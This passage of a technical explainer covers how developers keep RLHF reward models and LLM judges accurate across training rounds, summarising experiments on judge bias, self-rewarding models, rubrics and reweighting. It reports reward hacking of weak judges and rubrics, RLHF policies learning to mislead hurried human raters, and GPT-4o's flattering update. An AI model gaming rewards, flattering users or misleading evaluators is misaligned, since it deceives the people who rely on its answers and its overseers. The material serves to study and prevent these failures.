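Lee and colleagues gave the judge a description of the task, sometimes a few worked examples, and the two outputs. They read off the probabilities the judge assigned to "1" and "2" as the next token and scaled them to add up to one. These probabilities carry more information than a bare choice. If the judge gives the first output 60%, the reward model trains towards 60% instead of 100%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing consistently improved its agreement with people. Detailed instructions and worked examples helped only on some tasks.

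The order of the outputs can change the judge's choice, especially when the judge is a small model. Lee and colleagues therefore ran every comparison twice, reversing the order the second time, and averaged the results. Suppose the judge gives output A a 70% probability of being better when A comes first and 46% when A comes second. The average is 58%, a weak preference for A. A judge that always picked whichever output came first would average 50%, so its labels would be uninformative but would not favor either output.

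Swapping the order in which a model judge sees two outputs can't remove its preference for length or flattery, because those qualities stay with the output in either position. The judge prompt in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) includes an instruction to ignore length, but developers still have to measure whether the instruction works.

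Judges can also favour models similar to themselves, according to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026). Hiding which model wrote an output, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) does, helps, but a judge may still favour a familiar style. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) requires a judge that reports a broken rule to quote the passage that broke it, which lets people check the report.

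### Checking the judge against people

Developers should next compare the judge's labels with people's labels on the same pairs. The target is the rate at which two people agree, usually 60–75%. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task to choose their prompts. For summaries, they kept only pairs the human labellers were confident about, so their agreement figures for that task are probably higher than they would be on ordinary pairs.

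A judge's overall rate of agreement with people can hide a bias. Suppose people and a model judge label the same 500 pairs and agree on 360, or 72%. People prefer the longer output in 275 pairs, and the judge agrees on 248 of them. People prefer the shorter output in the other 225, and the judge agrees on only 112, which is no better than guessing. The judge picks the longer output in 361 pairs, compared with 275 for people, so a policy trained on its labels would learn to write too much.

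The check belongs in every round:

1. Draw a few hundred random pairs from the current policy's outputs, and add some that set a current output against an older one.
2. Have people label them all, with two people on some of the pairs to measure human agreement.
3. Have the judge label the same pairs in both orders.
4. Compare the labels overall, by prompt type, and by features such as length that the judge might favour.
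5. If agreement has fallen, change the instructions or the judge before training a reward model on the new labels.

Checking a model judge against people only at the start isn't enough, as the answer lengths from the first section show. People's true scores there are 0 for 100 words, 1 for 200 words and −1 for 600 words. Suppose a judge has the same preferences but adds one point for every 100 words, so it scores the three lengths 1, 3 and 5. The starting model writes answers of 100 and 200 words, and on those pairs the judge agrees with a person 68% of the time. That is higher than the 61% agreement between two people, because the judge chooses the popular answer more consistently than a person does, so it easily passes the first check. Once the policy writes 600-word answers, developers compare them with 200-word ones, and the judge's agreement with a person falls to 21%.

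### One round with a model judge

Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. They then trained a much smaller PaLM 2 policy against each reward model, and people ranked the policies' outputs. The table shows how often people preferred the first policy in each comparison.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
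|---|---|---|
| Model labels against the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels against the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| Model labels against human labels | 50% | 52% |
| Small judge scoring directly, against the starting model | 74% | 66% |

On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people rated as harmless 88% of replies from the policy trained on model labels, 76% from the one trained on human labels and 64% from the starting model. Since people did all the grading, a bias shared by two language models can't explain these results. Both trained policies wrote longer outputs than the starting model, but they still did better than it after Lee and colleagues corrected for length.

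However, the judge labelled a fixed set of pairs once, and the policy trained once against the resulting reward model. The experiment therefore shows that a good judge can replace people in a single round, but not what happens in the fourth round, after the policy has already trained three times on what the judge rewards.

The last row of the table comes from a variant that has no reward model. The judge rates each output from 1 to 10 during policy training, and the reward is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each. If it puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the reward is 7.1. Lee and colleagues presented this as a way to avoid stale reward models. The judge's errors still affect the reward, and the judge has to rate every output the policy generates in training.

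### Policies that judge themselves

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used a single model as both policy and judge. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of following instructions and 1,630 examples of grading answers, keeping only the grading examples that ranked the answers as people had.

In each round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each one out of 5. Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per answer because the scores varied. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a preference pair, unless their scores were equal. The model then trained on these pairs with DPO, and the trained version wrote and graded the answers in the next round. The first round had 3,964 pairs and the second had 6,942.

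GPT-4 compared successive versions of the model on 256 prompts. The second version beat the first on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The third beat the second on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also report that the model's grading came to agree more closely with human rankings. The gains didn't extend to mathematics and logical reasoning, and the researchers concluded that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They expected the improvement in grading to level off in practice.

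*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a step in which the model compares its own judgements, so that it trains on how to judge as well as how to answer. The win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that GPT-4 grades. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that self-rewarding methods, including Meta-Rewarding, still perform poorly in mathematics.

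The main figures for both methods come from GPT-4, so they are weaker evidence of what people want than Lee and colleagues' human rankings. Both methods also use human labels only at the start. If the model comes to overrate a habit, it will write that way and reward it, and nothing in the loop would correct this.

Freezing the judge stops it from changing along with the policy, but also from improving. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a fixed copy of the starting model compares the outputs for each prompt in pairs, using one criterion at a time from a written rubric. An output's reward for a criterion is the share of the other outputs it beats. Training starts with one criterion and adds more in stages. The newest gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally.

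### Updating the judge during training

In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried a third arrangement, in which its model Kimi K2 judges its own outputs. For open-ended requests such as creative writing, the model compares pairs of its outputs using rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some target known exploits, and human annotators wrote others for particular kinds of request. The company first used existing preference data to teach the model to judge.

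During policy training, Moonshot kept updating the judge using the policy's latest outputs on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. This gave the judge fresh feedback that didn't depend on its own judgements. Moonshot intended this to improve how the judge evaluates open-ended writing as well.

Feedback on checkable tasks can keep a model judge accurate about which solutions work, and it costs almost nothing per label. But a judge could get better at checking proofs and stay just as biased when judging whether an essay is too flattering, so developers need to measure its agreement with people on open-ended outputs separately.

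Another approach leaves the judge alone and rewrites the rubric. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and write long, cited reports. Before training, a language model searched for material on each question and wrote a set of permanent criteria. During training, the loop ran as follows:

1. The policy wrote several reports on each question.
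2. GPT-4.1 read the reports together with the existing criteria and wrote new ones. Positive criteria covered useful content that the old criteria missed. Negative criteria covered bad habits, such as copying retrieved text word for word to get a high citation score.
3. GPT-4.1-mini scored each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion.
4. The policy trained on the weighted scores.
5. The system dropped any criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and kept a limited number of those on which the scores varied most.

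Without the evolving criteria, the average benchmark score was up to 2 points lower, and the gap widened during training. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement didn't depend on rewriting the rubric. Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model they had started training from. After 1,000 steps the policy had gained 4.4 points, compared to 5.7 with the GPT models. The benchmarks grade reports against rubrics that people wrote or checked, so they may share the strengths and weaknesses of rubrics.

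Dropping criteria that don't vary makes sense here because training rewards each report relative to others on the same question. If every report copies its sources, a criterion against copying lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change the policy. But this also means the method can detect an exploit only while some outputs still avoid it. After that, it needs outputs without the exploit from another source, such as an earlier policy. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* uses a separate teacher model as that source, and writes criteria by comparing the teacher's outputs with the current policy's.

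### What refreshing on a judge's labels can't remove

A judge is itself a proxy for people, so a reward model trained on its labels has two separate errors. If r is the reward model's score for an output, j the judge's score and g the gold score, all on the same scale, then

r − g = (r − j) + (j − g)

Fresh labels from the judge shrink the first term but don't change the second, however often the developers refresh. In the answer-length example, the judge scores a 600-word answer 2 points above a 200-word one, so unlimited labels would teach the reward model that people choose the longer answer 88% of the time, when they actually choose it 12% of the time. The reward model would still do well on every test against the judge's labels.

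This applies only to systematic errors. If the judge is inconsistent on close pairs, its mistakes partly cancel out over many labels, and a reward model trained on them can be more reliable than any single label. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that judges make systematic errors too, and that a reward based on model labels reproduces the judge's blind spots and stylistic preferences.

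A good way to test the objection is to have the judge score the policy's outputs directly. This is the limiting case of refreshing on a judge's labels, since r always equals j and only the second term remains. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran such an experiment at the data-labelling company Scale AI. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge decided whether an answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. One pair of runs used GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

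To find the judges' errors, they compared the judges with a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 training steps, they measured the share of criteria the judge had just begun to mark as met that all three panel members rejected.

| | Medical, weak judge | Medical, strong judge | Science, weak judge | Science, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
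| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Criteria wrongly marked as met before training | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the score of the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Two larger policies, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge in the same way on the medical questions.

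The results support the objection and also show how much depends on the judge. Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited two to four times as many criteria as the strong one, but over the course of training it wrongly credited about seven times as many. The policy was moving towards outputs that the weak judge misread, so the judge's accuracy on the starting model's outputs was a poor guide to how it would do later. This is a strong reason to repeat the agreement check every round.

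Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these errors into three groups of similar size. In the first, the judge accepted part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts. In the second, it credited a point that the answer only implied. In the third, it accepted something merely related to what the criterion asked for. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both judges, though the better judge made these errors less often. Developers can therefore warn the judge about these mistakes in its instructions and split compound criteria before training begins.

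The panel consists of language models, so it could share the judges' errors. Its members also agreed with human experts only about as well as experts agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration once, so they can't measure how much the results vary between runs.

The paper offers a cheaper warning sign that needs no panel. The policy generates ten answers to each question with the rubric in its prompt, and the paper measures how much less likely the policy would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric unprompted, but with the weak judges it stopped shrinking partway through training. In every run, the gap's best point was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the weak judge's own score never indicated that training should stop.

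### Rubrics that leave things out

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it has. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the starting model, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it didn't.

The panel also rated both models from 1 to 7 on five qualities. The trained policy gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance, 2.91 on conciseness and 1.02 overall. The rubrics may explain this, because about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain and under 9% to errors or content it should avoid. The facts a good answer mentions are easier to list than all the ways an answer can be wrong or bloated. During training, the share of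 "should contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "should avoid" criteria it met fell slightly.

Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is a correlation, and they didn't test rubrics with a different balance. If the explanation is right, though, more labels under the same rubric would make the policy wordier. Criteria that change during training could help if they include new negative ones, as in *DR Tulu*. Baldo and colleagues go further by having a model write only penalties while a preference reward model supplies the main score.

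Other papers address rubric exploits at different points. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs flawed criteria before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of criteria at every step so that the policy doesn't train against a fixed rubric. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same outputs to measure the result. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge to show exactly when the policy starts to exploit them. A team could use the same method to check whether its own monitoring works.

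### The limits of people

Human labels have the same structural weakness, because a labeller's choice is a proxy for what is good. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether answers to programming problems and questions about long passages were correct. RLHF didn't make the policies better at the tasks, but it made their answers more convincing. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programming problems.

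The same people working under the same time limit would keep labelling convincing wrong answers as good, and each refresh would teach the reward model to score those answers highly. Giving labellers more time, a reference answer, or a way to run the code might help. A model judge with access to tests could be more accurate than a hurried person on such tasks.

Baldo and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that psychiatrists agree poorly when they rate language models' answers, even after training on a shared rubric. When experts disagree like that, a model judge's agreement with any one of them is weak evidence that the judge is accurate.

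### Labels from a product's users

Users provide feedback on the current policy's outputs to their own prompts at almost no cost per label, which makes them an attractive source of labels for frequent refreshes. But relying on their feedback is risky, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 the company released an update that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable, and it began to withdraw the update three days later.

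OpenAI published an explanation in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can also favour agreeable answers. Offline tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

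The users' ratings were fresh and came from real use, but they measured whether people liked an answer at the moment they read it, and flattery scores well on that measure. Version 12 of Meta's character-chat model had a similar problem, because the reward model trained on user conversations overrated its replies. User feedback is therefore safer as one signal among several, with a separate check on whatever it is likely to over-reward. In OpenAI's case, a larger user trial would not have provided that check, because it would have measured the same thing.

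### Combining people and judges

Simply pooling human and model labels may not help. Lee and colleagues tried it and saw no improvement over human labels alone, though they thought other ways of combining the two might work. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes 2026 work on a method that learns from many biased model labels and a few good human ones, with mathematical guarantees that it recovers people's preferences.

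A simple form of this idea corrects a measured win rate. The judge labels many pairs, people and the judge both label a small separate set, and

corrected rate = judge's rate on the large set + (people's rate − judge's rate on the small set)

Suppose the judge prefers the new policy to the old one on 60% of 10,000 prompts. On another 500 prompts, the judge prefers the new policy on 61% and people prefer it on 54%. Subtracting that 7-point gap from 60% gives a corrected rate of 53%. Without the human labels, the developers would have put the new policy 10 points above 50% instead of 3.

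The correction removes the judge's bias, but it improves precision only if the judge usually agrees with people on individual pairs. If they agree on 70% of the 500 human-labeled pairs, the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give 2.2 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 labels makes the estimate less precise. At 85% agreement, the standard error falls to 1.8 points, about what 790 human labels would give. Two people often agree less than 75% of the time, so a judge will rarely reach 85% on ordinary preference pairs. It is more likely to reach it on narrow questions with clear answers, such as whether a summary includes a given fact.

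For training labels, people are most useful where the judge is likely to be wrong. In a round of 10,000 comparisons, developers could have the judge label 9,000 and people label 1,000. Half of the human labels could go to random pairs, to give an unbiased estimate of how often the judge agrees with people. The other half could go to pairs where two judges from different model families disagree, or where the policy's highest-scoring output differs sharply from an ordinary one. At the same prices as before, this split would cost at most about a fifth as much as having people label every pair. No published experiment has compared this split with others.

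When people and the judge disagree systematically, developers should follow the human labels and correct or discard the judge's labels on similar pairs. Otherwise the judge's 9,000 labels will outweigh the 1,000 human labels in the reward model's training. A human label can also be more useful for correcting the judge's instructions than as training data, because better instructions improve all the judge's later labels.

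Developers can use a second model judge to detect problems between human checks, as in *Rubric Dropout*, provided that its scores never enter the reward. If the policy trains against both judges, it can learn to exploit errors that the judges share, and developers will need a third judge to detect this.

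## Updating the reward model without new preference labels

Sometimes neither people nor model judges can label new outputs in time. The next batch of human labels may be weeks away, or the judge may have failed its agreement check. Developers can still sample as many fresh outputs from the policy as they want, and for some tasks a program can check whether an answer is right. Researchers have proposed several ways to update a reward model from these sources alone. The methods differ mainly in where the training signal comes from, which also determines how far a team can trust the result.

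### Labels made from the policy's own outputs

Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, proposed an early method of this kind at Alibaba. It works as follows:

1. Run ordinary RLHF once, with 10,000 labelled pairs, to get a reward model and a policy.
2. Have the policy write ten outputs for each instruction in a set of 20,000 unlabelled ones.
3. Retrain the reward model on the old labels and a signal extracted from the new outputs.
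4. Train a new policy against it, starting again from the SFT model.

For one of the two signals they tried, they treated two outputs for the same instruction as versions of the same thing, and trained the reward model's internal representation to keep what the outputs share and discard the rest. This seems risky because two answers to one question can differ in quality, which a reward model has to measure.

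The other signal is a synthetic preference label. A smaller language model groups the ten outputs by meaning. If the largest group holds at least half of them, the method labels that group's highest-scoring output as preferred and a random output from another group as rejected. Otherwise, it skips the instruction.

Synthetic labels worked better. Lang and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter policies with an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions. People preferred the ordinary RLHF policy to the OpenAI model 55.1% of the time, and the retrained policy 57.4% of the time. On two smaller benchmarks graded by a language model, the gains were 3 and 5 points, or only three or four prompts each.

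The labels matched the study's simulated annotators on only 59% of pairs, where guessing would match 50%. By the calculation used earlier for label budgets, labels that are 59% accurate carry about a fifth as much information each as labels that are 70% accurate. Much of the gain came without grouping. When the old reward model labelled pairs of new outputs directly, an approach that *West-of-N* (2024) also describes, its labels were 56% accurate and the simulated win rate rose from 46.8% to 48.9%. Grouping raised it to 50.2%.

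The method also assumes that the answer a policy gives most often is the best one. If the policy makes the same false claim in eight outputs out of ten, the method labels outputs that contain it as preferred. The preferred outputs averaged 510 characters and the rejected ones 449, so the labels could strengthen a bias towards length. The confidence threshold tends to filter out subjective and creative instructions, where answers naturally vary and developers most need preference labels.

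In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama reimplemented the synthetic-label version from its description. Their reimplementation did worse than ordinary RLHF in three of four comparisons. They trained their reward models on about 278,000 labelled pairs, which may have left little for weak labels to add.

### Giving old labels new weights

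Ackermann and colleagues use the old labels again, but give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. For a labelled pair of outputs A and B, the weight is

w = (π(A) / π₀(A)) × (π(B) / π₀(B))

where π is the current policy and π₀ is the starting model that wrote the pair. The training penalty for each label is multiplied by w. People's preferences don't appear in the formula because they judge a pair the same way whichever model wrote it. The training signal is still entirely human (or, in these experiments, the gold reward model's), and the new policy supplies only the probabilities.

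The answer-length example, with invented numbers, shows what this can and can't do. The reward model can only fit a straight line. The old data contain 900 comparisons of 100-word and 200-word answers, and 100 comparisons of 200-word and 320-word answers. Since then, the policy has become half as likely to write 100 words, 1.5 times as likely to write 200 and twice as likely to write 320.

The new policy is therefore 1.5 × 2 = 3 times as likely as the old one to produce a pair of 200 and 320 words, so each old pair with those lengths gets a weight of 3. A pair of 100 and 200 words gets a weight of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The table shows how often people choose the longer answer and what the line predicts before and after reweighting.

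| Comparison | Equal weights | New weights | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words against 100 | 70% | 63% | 73% |
| 320 words against 200 | 73% | 66% | 48% |
| 600 words against 200 | 97% | 90% | 12% |

The reweighted line is closer to people's choices on the pairs the policy now writes more often, and further from them on the pairs it writes less often. Reweighting helps here only because a straight line can't fit both sets of labels. A curve that matched both with equal weights would gain nothing from it. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) also finds trouble most likely when the reward model is too simple to represent true preferences. In its analysis, retraining on the policy's outputs can then reinforce the errors that the policy exploits. The paper treats importance weighting, the general name for this technique, as complementary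 to its own remedy, which changes how the policy trains.

The old data contain no 600-word answers, so reweighting the data adds no evidence about them. The prediction for them falls from 97% to 90% only because the line has become flatter. In theory, a language model gives every possible output some probability, so with unlimited data the weights would correct the reward model everywhere. But a finite dataset omits almost everything the starting model rarely writes, and new exploits are likely to be among those outputs.

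With real outputs, the weights can also become very large. If a summary has 50 tokens and the policy is 10% more likely to write each of them, the whole summary is 1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117 times as likely, and a pair of such summaries gets a weight of nearly 14,000. A few pairs would dominate training. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raise each weight to the power 0.001 in their language model experiments. That turns 14,000 into 1.01 and 3 into 1.001, so the reward model trains on almost equally weighted data.

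The method still beat ordinary RLHF in every setting tested. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the gold reward model scored the policy's summaries higher than the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary RLHF, averaged over three random seeds. On chatbot prompts, the gains were only about 3 points.

Weights this flat are unlikely to explain an 11-point gain. The method also measures the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, and a separate test with one random seed shows how much that change matters.

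| Summarization, 1-billion-parameter policy | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | 59.6% |
| Old reward model, KL penalty measured from the previous policy | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Moving the reference point for the penalty accounts for about two-thirds of the three-stage gain without any change to the reward model. The rest may come from the weights, or from training against a second reward model with different random errors. Retraining with equal weights would distinguish these explanations, but the ablation above doesn't include it. The amount of flattening made no consistent difference. Powers from 0.001 to 0.03 gave win rates between 70.0% and 74.3%.

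The formula also requires the probability that the original model gave to each labelled output. A team can't calculate the weights if it bought its preference data, or if it collected the data from several models and kept no copies of those models.

### Showing the reward model the policy's internal state

The third method changes what the reward model takes as input. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state, which it uses to predict what comes next. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, feed the policy's hidden states to the reward model alongside the text. They call the method R2M. Each training step goes through the following stages:

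1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt, and the system saves its hidden states.
2. A small added module picks out relevant information from the hidden states and combines it with the reward model's own representation of the text. The share given to the hidden states grows over training.
3. The reward model scores the outputs and the policy trains on the scores.
4. The reward model scores the outputs again with the updated policy's hidden states. The highest scorer becomes the preferred output and the lowest scorer the rejected one.
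5. The added module and the final scoring layer train on these pairs. An extra term in the training objective spreads the scores within each group further apart. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, so the update takes little compute.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy, R2M raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark that GPT-4 grades, from 30.2% to 38.2%, while the replies became 8% shorter. On summarization, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%.

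The controls suggest the hidden states matter. When Huang and colleagues replaced them with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 26.4%, below that of ordinary training. They also tried updating only the scoring layer on the reward model's own rankings, without hidden states. That version gained 1.6 points on AlpacaEval, but on summarization it dropped to 66.9%, more than 8 points below a reward model that never changed, so training a reward model on its own rankings can make results worse.

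R2M still takes its training pairs from the reward model's own scores. In the answer-length example, the reward model scores a 600-word answer 4 points above a 200-word one. R2M would label the 600-word answer as preferred, and the update would push the two scores further apart. The hidden states may change the ranking indirectly, because the module that processes them is also learning, but the loop has no signal that identifies a wrong ranking. Singhal and colleagues avoided this risk in AERO by training the reward model only on real labels.

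Huang and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy on held-out preference labels rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with another. This gain is surprising for training without labels, and it fits their view that hidden states contain information about preferences. But the held-out pairs come from an existing dataset, so the test doesn't show how accurate the reward model is on the trained policy's outputs. R2M's scores and KL divergence also rose faster than in ordinary training. Huang and colleagues attribute this to more effective learning, and the benchmark results support them, but overoptimization can also make both measures rise faster.

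### Updating on answers that a program can check

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses a signal from outside the policy and the reward model. It trains the policy on mathematics problems with reference answers and updates the reward model at every step. The reward model takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's solution, and returns a score between 0 and 1.

A simple program could compare the final answers instead, but it often fails to recognize an answer in an unusual format. On a test set, the program marked 360 solutions as correct, and 345 of them were. It also rejected 204 of the 549 correct solutions. Its "correct" verdicts are therefore reliable and its "incorrect" ones much less so, and Hong and colleagues built the update around that difference:

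1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and trains on the reward model's scores for them.
2. The program checks the solutions, and the system picks one at random from those marked correct. This is the positive example.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. The program checks that the answer no longer matches, and the assistant tries again if it does. This is the negative example.
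4. The reward model trains to score the positive example above the negative one. If the system can't build a valid pair, it skips the problem.

With a fixed reward model, accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while the average training reward climbed towards 1.0. With joint updates, the training reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. The table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy.

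| Reward during training | MATH500 | Average of five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.63% | 54.93% |
| Program only | 57.55% | 57.48% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.70% | 29.2% |
| Jointly updated reward model | 58.05% | 58.02% |

The average for the fixed reward model is recalculated from its five scores because the paper's figure of 38.91% doesn't match them. A second policy, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, showed the same pattern.

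The fixed reward model scored 89.4% on a test of judging solutions, ahead of a verifier with 9 billion parameters. During joint training, the reward model's accuracy on that test moved by less than half a point, staying near 89.7%, even though the updates were preventing the collapse. A fixed test set therefore couldn't distinguish a reward model that the policy could exploit from one that it couldn't.

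Joint updating scored only half a point higher than the program alone, a difference of two or three problems out of 500. The experiment is good evidence that updating a reward model can prevent collapse, but weak evidence that a team with a checking program needs a reward model.

The method needs reference answers as input to the reward model, to find positive examples, and to confirm that negative ones are wrong. An essay or a piece of advice has no final answer to match, so the program could not supply either kind of example. Hong and colleagues list this dependence on reference answers as a limitation, along with the extra compute and the need for an assistant model. Moonshot's updates to its judge, described in the previous section, have the same limitation.

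*RLAnything* (2026) updates the training environment along with the policy and the reward model. It reports that, on computer-use tasks, a policy trained only on the updated reward model's step-by-step scores did better than one trained with human-written scripts that check the outcome. Its coding experiments still rely on checkable answers, in the form of unit tests.

### What unlabelled outputs can't provide

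In the answer-length example, a straight line and a curve that peaks at 200 words both fit the first labels exactly. If the policy then writes a million 600-word answers, both still fit the labels, because the new text contains no information about which answers people prefer. A few human comparisons of 600-word and 200-word answers would be enough to choose between the line and the curve.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes the same limit formally. Developers could train the reward model directly on the policy's worst exploits if they knew how the learned reward differed from the true one. In RLHF they don't know this, so they have to show the policy's outputs to people. Wang and colleagues add that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other without outside evidence can settle on shortcuts that satisfy both.

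Unlabelled outputs can still help in narrower ways. They can reveal knowledge the policy gained in pretraining, which may be why grouping answers by meaning produced slightly better labels than the reward model alone. They also show where several reward models disagree, and so which pairs people should label first.

A team training on a mixture of tasks could use updates like Cooper's on problems with reference answers and keep its human labels for open-ended prompts. For those prompts, the simplest change is to measure the KL penalty from the previous round's policy, which needs no synthetic labels and produced most of the gain in Ackermann and colleagues' ablation. Without new human labels, however, this lets the policy move further from the outputs that people have judged. If the team also updates the reward model on labels that the reward model generated, it should keep the old version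 and compare both on a few hundred fresh human comparisons before training the policy further.

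## Retraining the reward model and restarting the policy

Once new labels arrive, developers must decide which labels to train the reward model on, which weights to start it from, whether to combine it with earlier reward models, and where to start the policy. Wolf and colleagues compared options for three of these four decisions in one simulation. They always started the reward model from the same original weights, so the evidence on that decision comes from elsewhere.

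### The experiment

Their prompts came from AlpacaFarm, a public set of 52,000 instructions for simulating RLHF. They used 10,000 to fine-tune the starting model, drew the prompts for labelling from another 20,000, trained the policy on a further 20,000 and kept the last 2,000 for testing. The policy was a 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, an open language model. The reward models had 70 million or 160 million parameters, and the gold model had 7 billion.

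Wolf and colleagues ran every configuration for the four rounds described in the first section, with 1,000 new labelled pairs and 6,000 steps of policy training in each round. They trained each new reward model for five passes over its labels. They repeated each configuration with eight random seeds, except for one that they had the resources to run only four times. Four rounds took about 35 hours on a single GPU, and scoring the results with the gold model took another 18, so eight runs of one configuration used more than 400 GPU-hours.

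The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, a tenth of the weight in Anthropic's 2022 runs. A policy 200 nats from its reference model lost only 0.02 points of reward, so the penalty did almost nothing to stop overoptimization. The weak penalty made differences between the configurations easy to see, but some of the riskier options might work better with a heavier one.

### Which labels to keep

Wolf and colleagues tried three ways to build the reward model's training set. The first used only the latest round's labels. The second used all the labels so far, which came to 4,000 pairs by the fourth round. The third sampled a total of 1,000 pairs from all the rounds so far. In each round of these comparisons, the policy restarted from the starting model and trained against only the newest reward model.

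Training on all the labels gave the highest gold reward, mainly at distances of 50 to 200 nats from the starting model. Beyond 200 nats, the first round's policies collapsed to negative gold rewards, while the fourth round's policies kept positive rewards with all three training sets. The paper's introduction describes the advantage of using all the labels as dramatic, but its results section says only that the other two training sets "do not quite match" the full set.

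The fixed-size sample did slightly better than the latest labels alone. Both had 1,000 pairs, so the small difference is the benefit of including old labels without increasing the total. Most of the advantage of keeping all the labels therefore probably comes from having more of them, which is also the paper's explanation. A team might do as well with 4,000 fresh labels if it could afford them, but it has already paid for the old ones.

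Dropping old labels can also bring back an exploit that an earlier round removed. In the answer-length example, the first labels compare 100-word and 200-word answers, and the policy learns to write 600-word answers. Labellers then compare 600-word answers with 200-word ones and mostly choose the shorter. If the next reward model trains only on these new labels, it can fit them with a straight line that falls by half a point for every 100 words. It would then score a 100-word answer above a 200-word one, although people prefer the 200-word answer 73% of the time.

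The policy now writes the shortest answers it can. If the minimum is 100 words, labellers compare 100-word answers with 200-word ones and choose the longer, as they did in the first round. A reward model trained only on these labels again gives longer answers higher reward, and the policy goes back to writing 600 words. Keeping both sets of labels prevents this cycle, because no straight line relating reward to length fits both.

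Nothing so stark happened in Wolf and colleagues' four rounds. Reward models trained only on the latest labels still improved on those from the first round, though average scores wouldn't show whether a particular exploit had returned.

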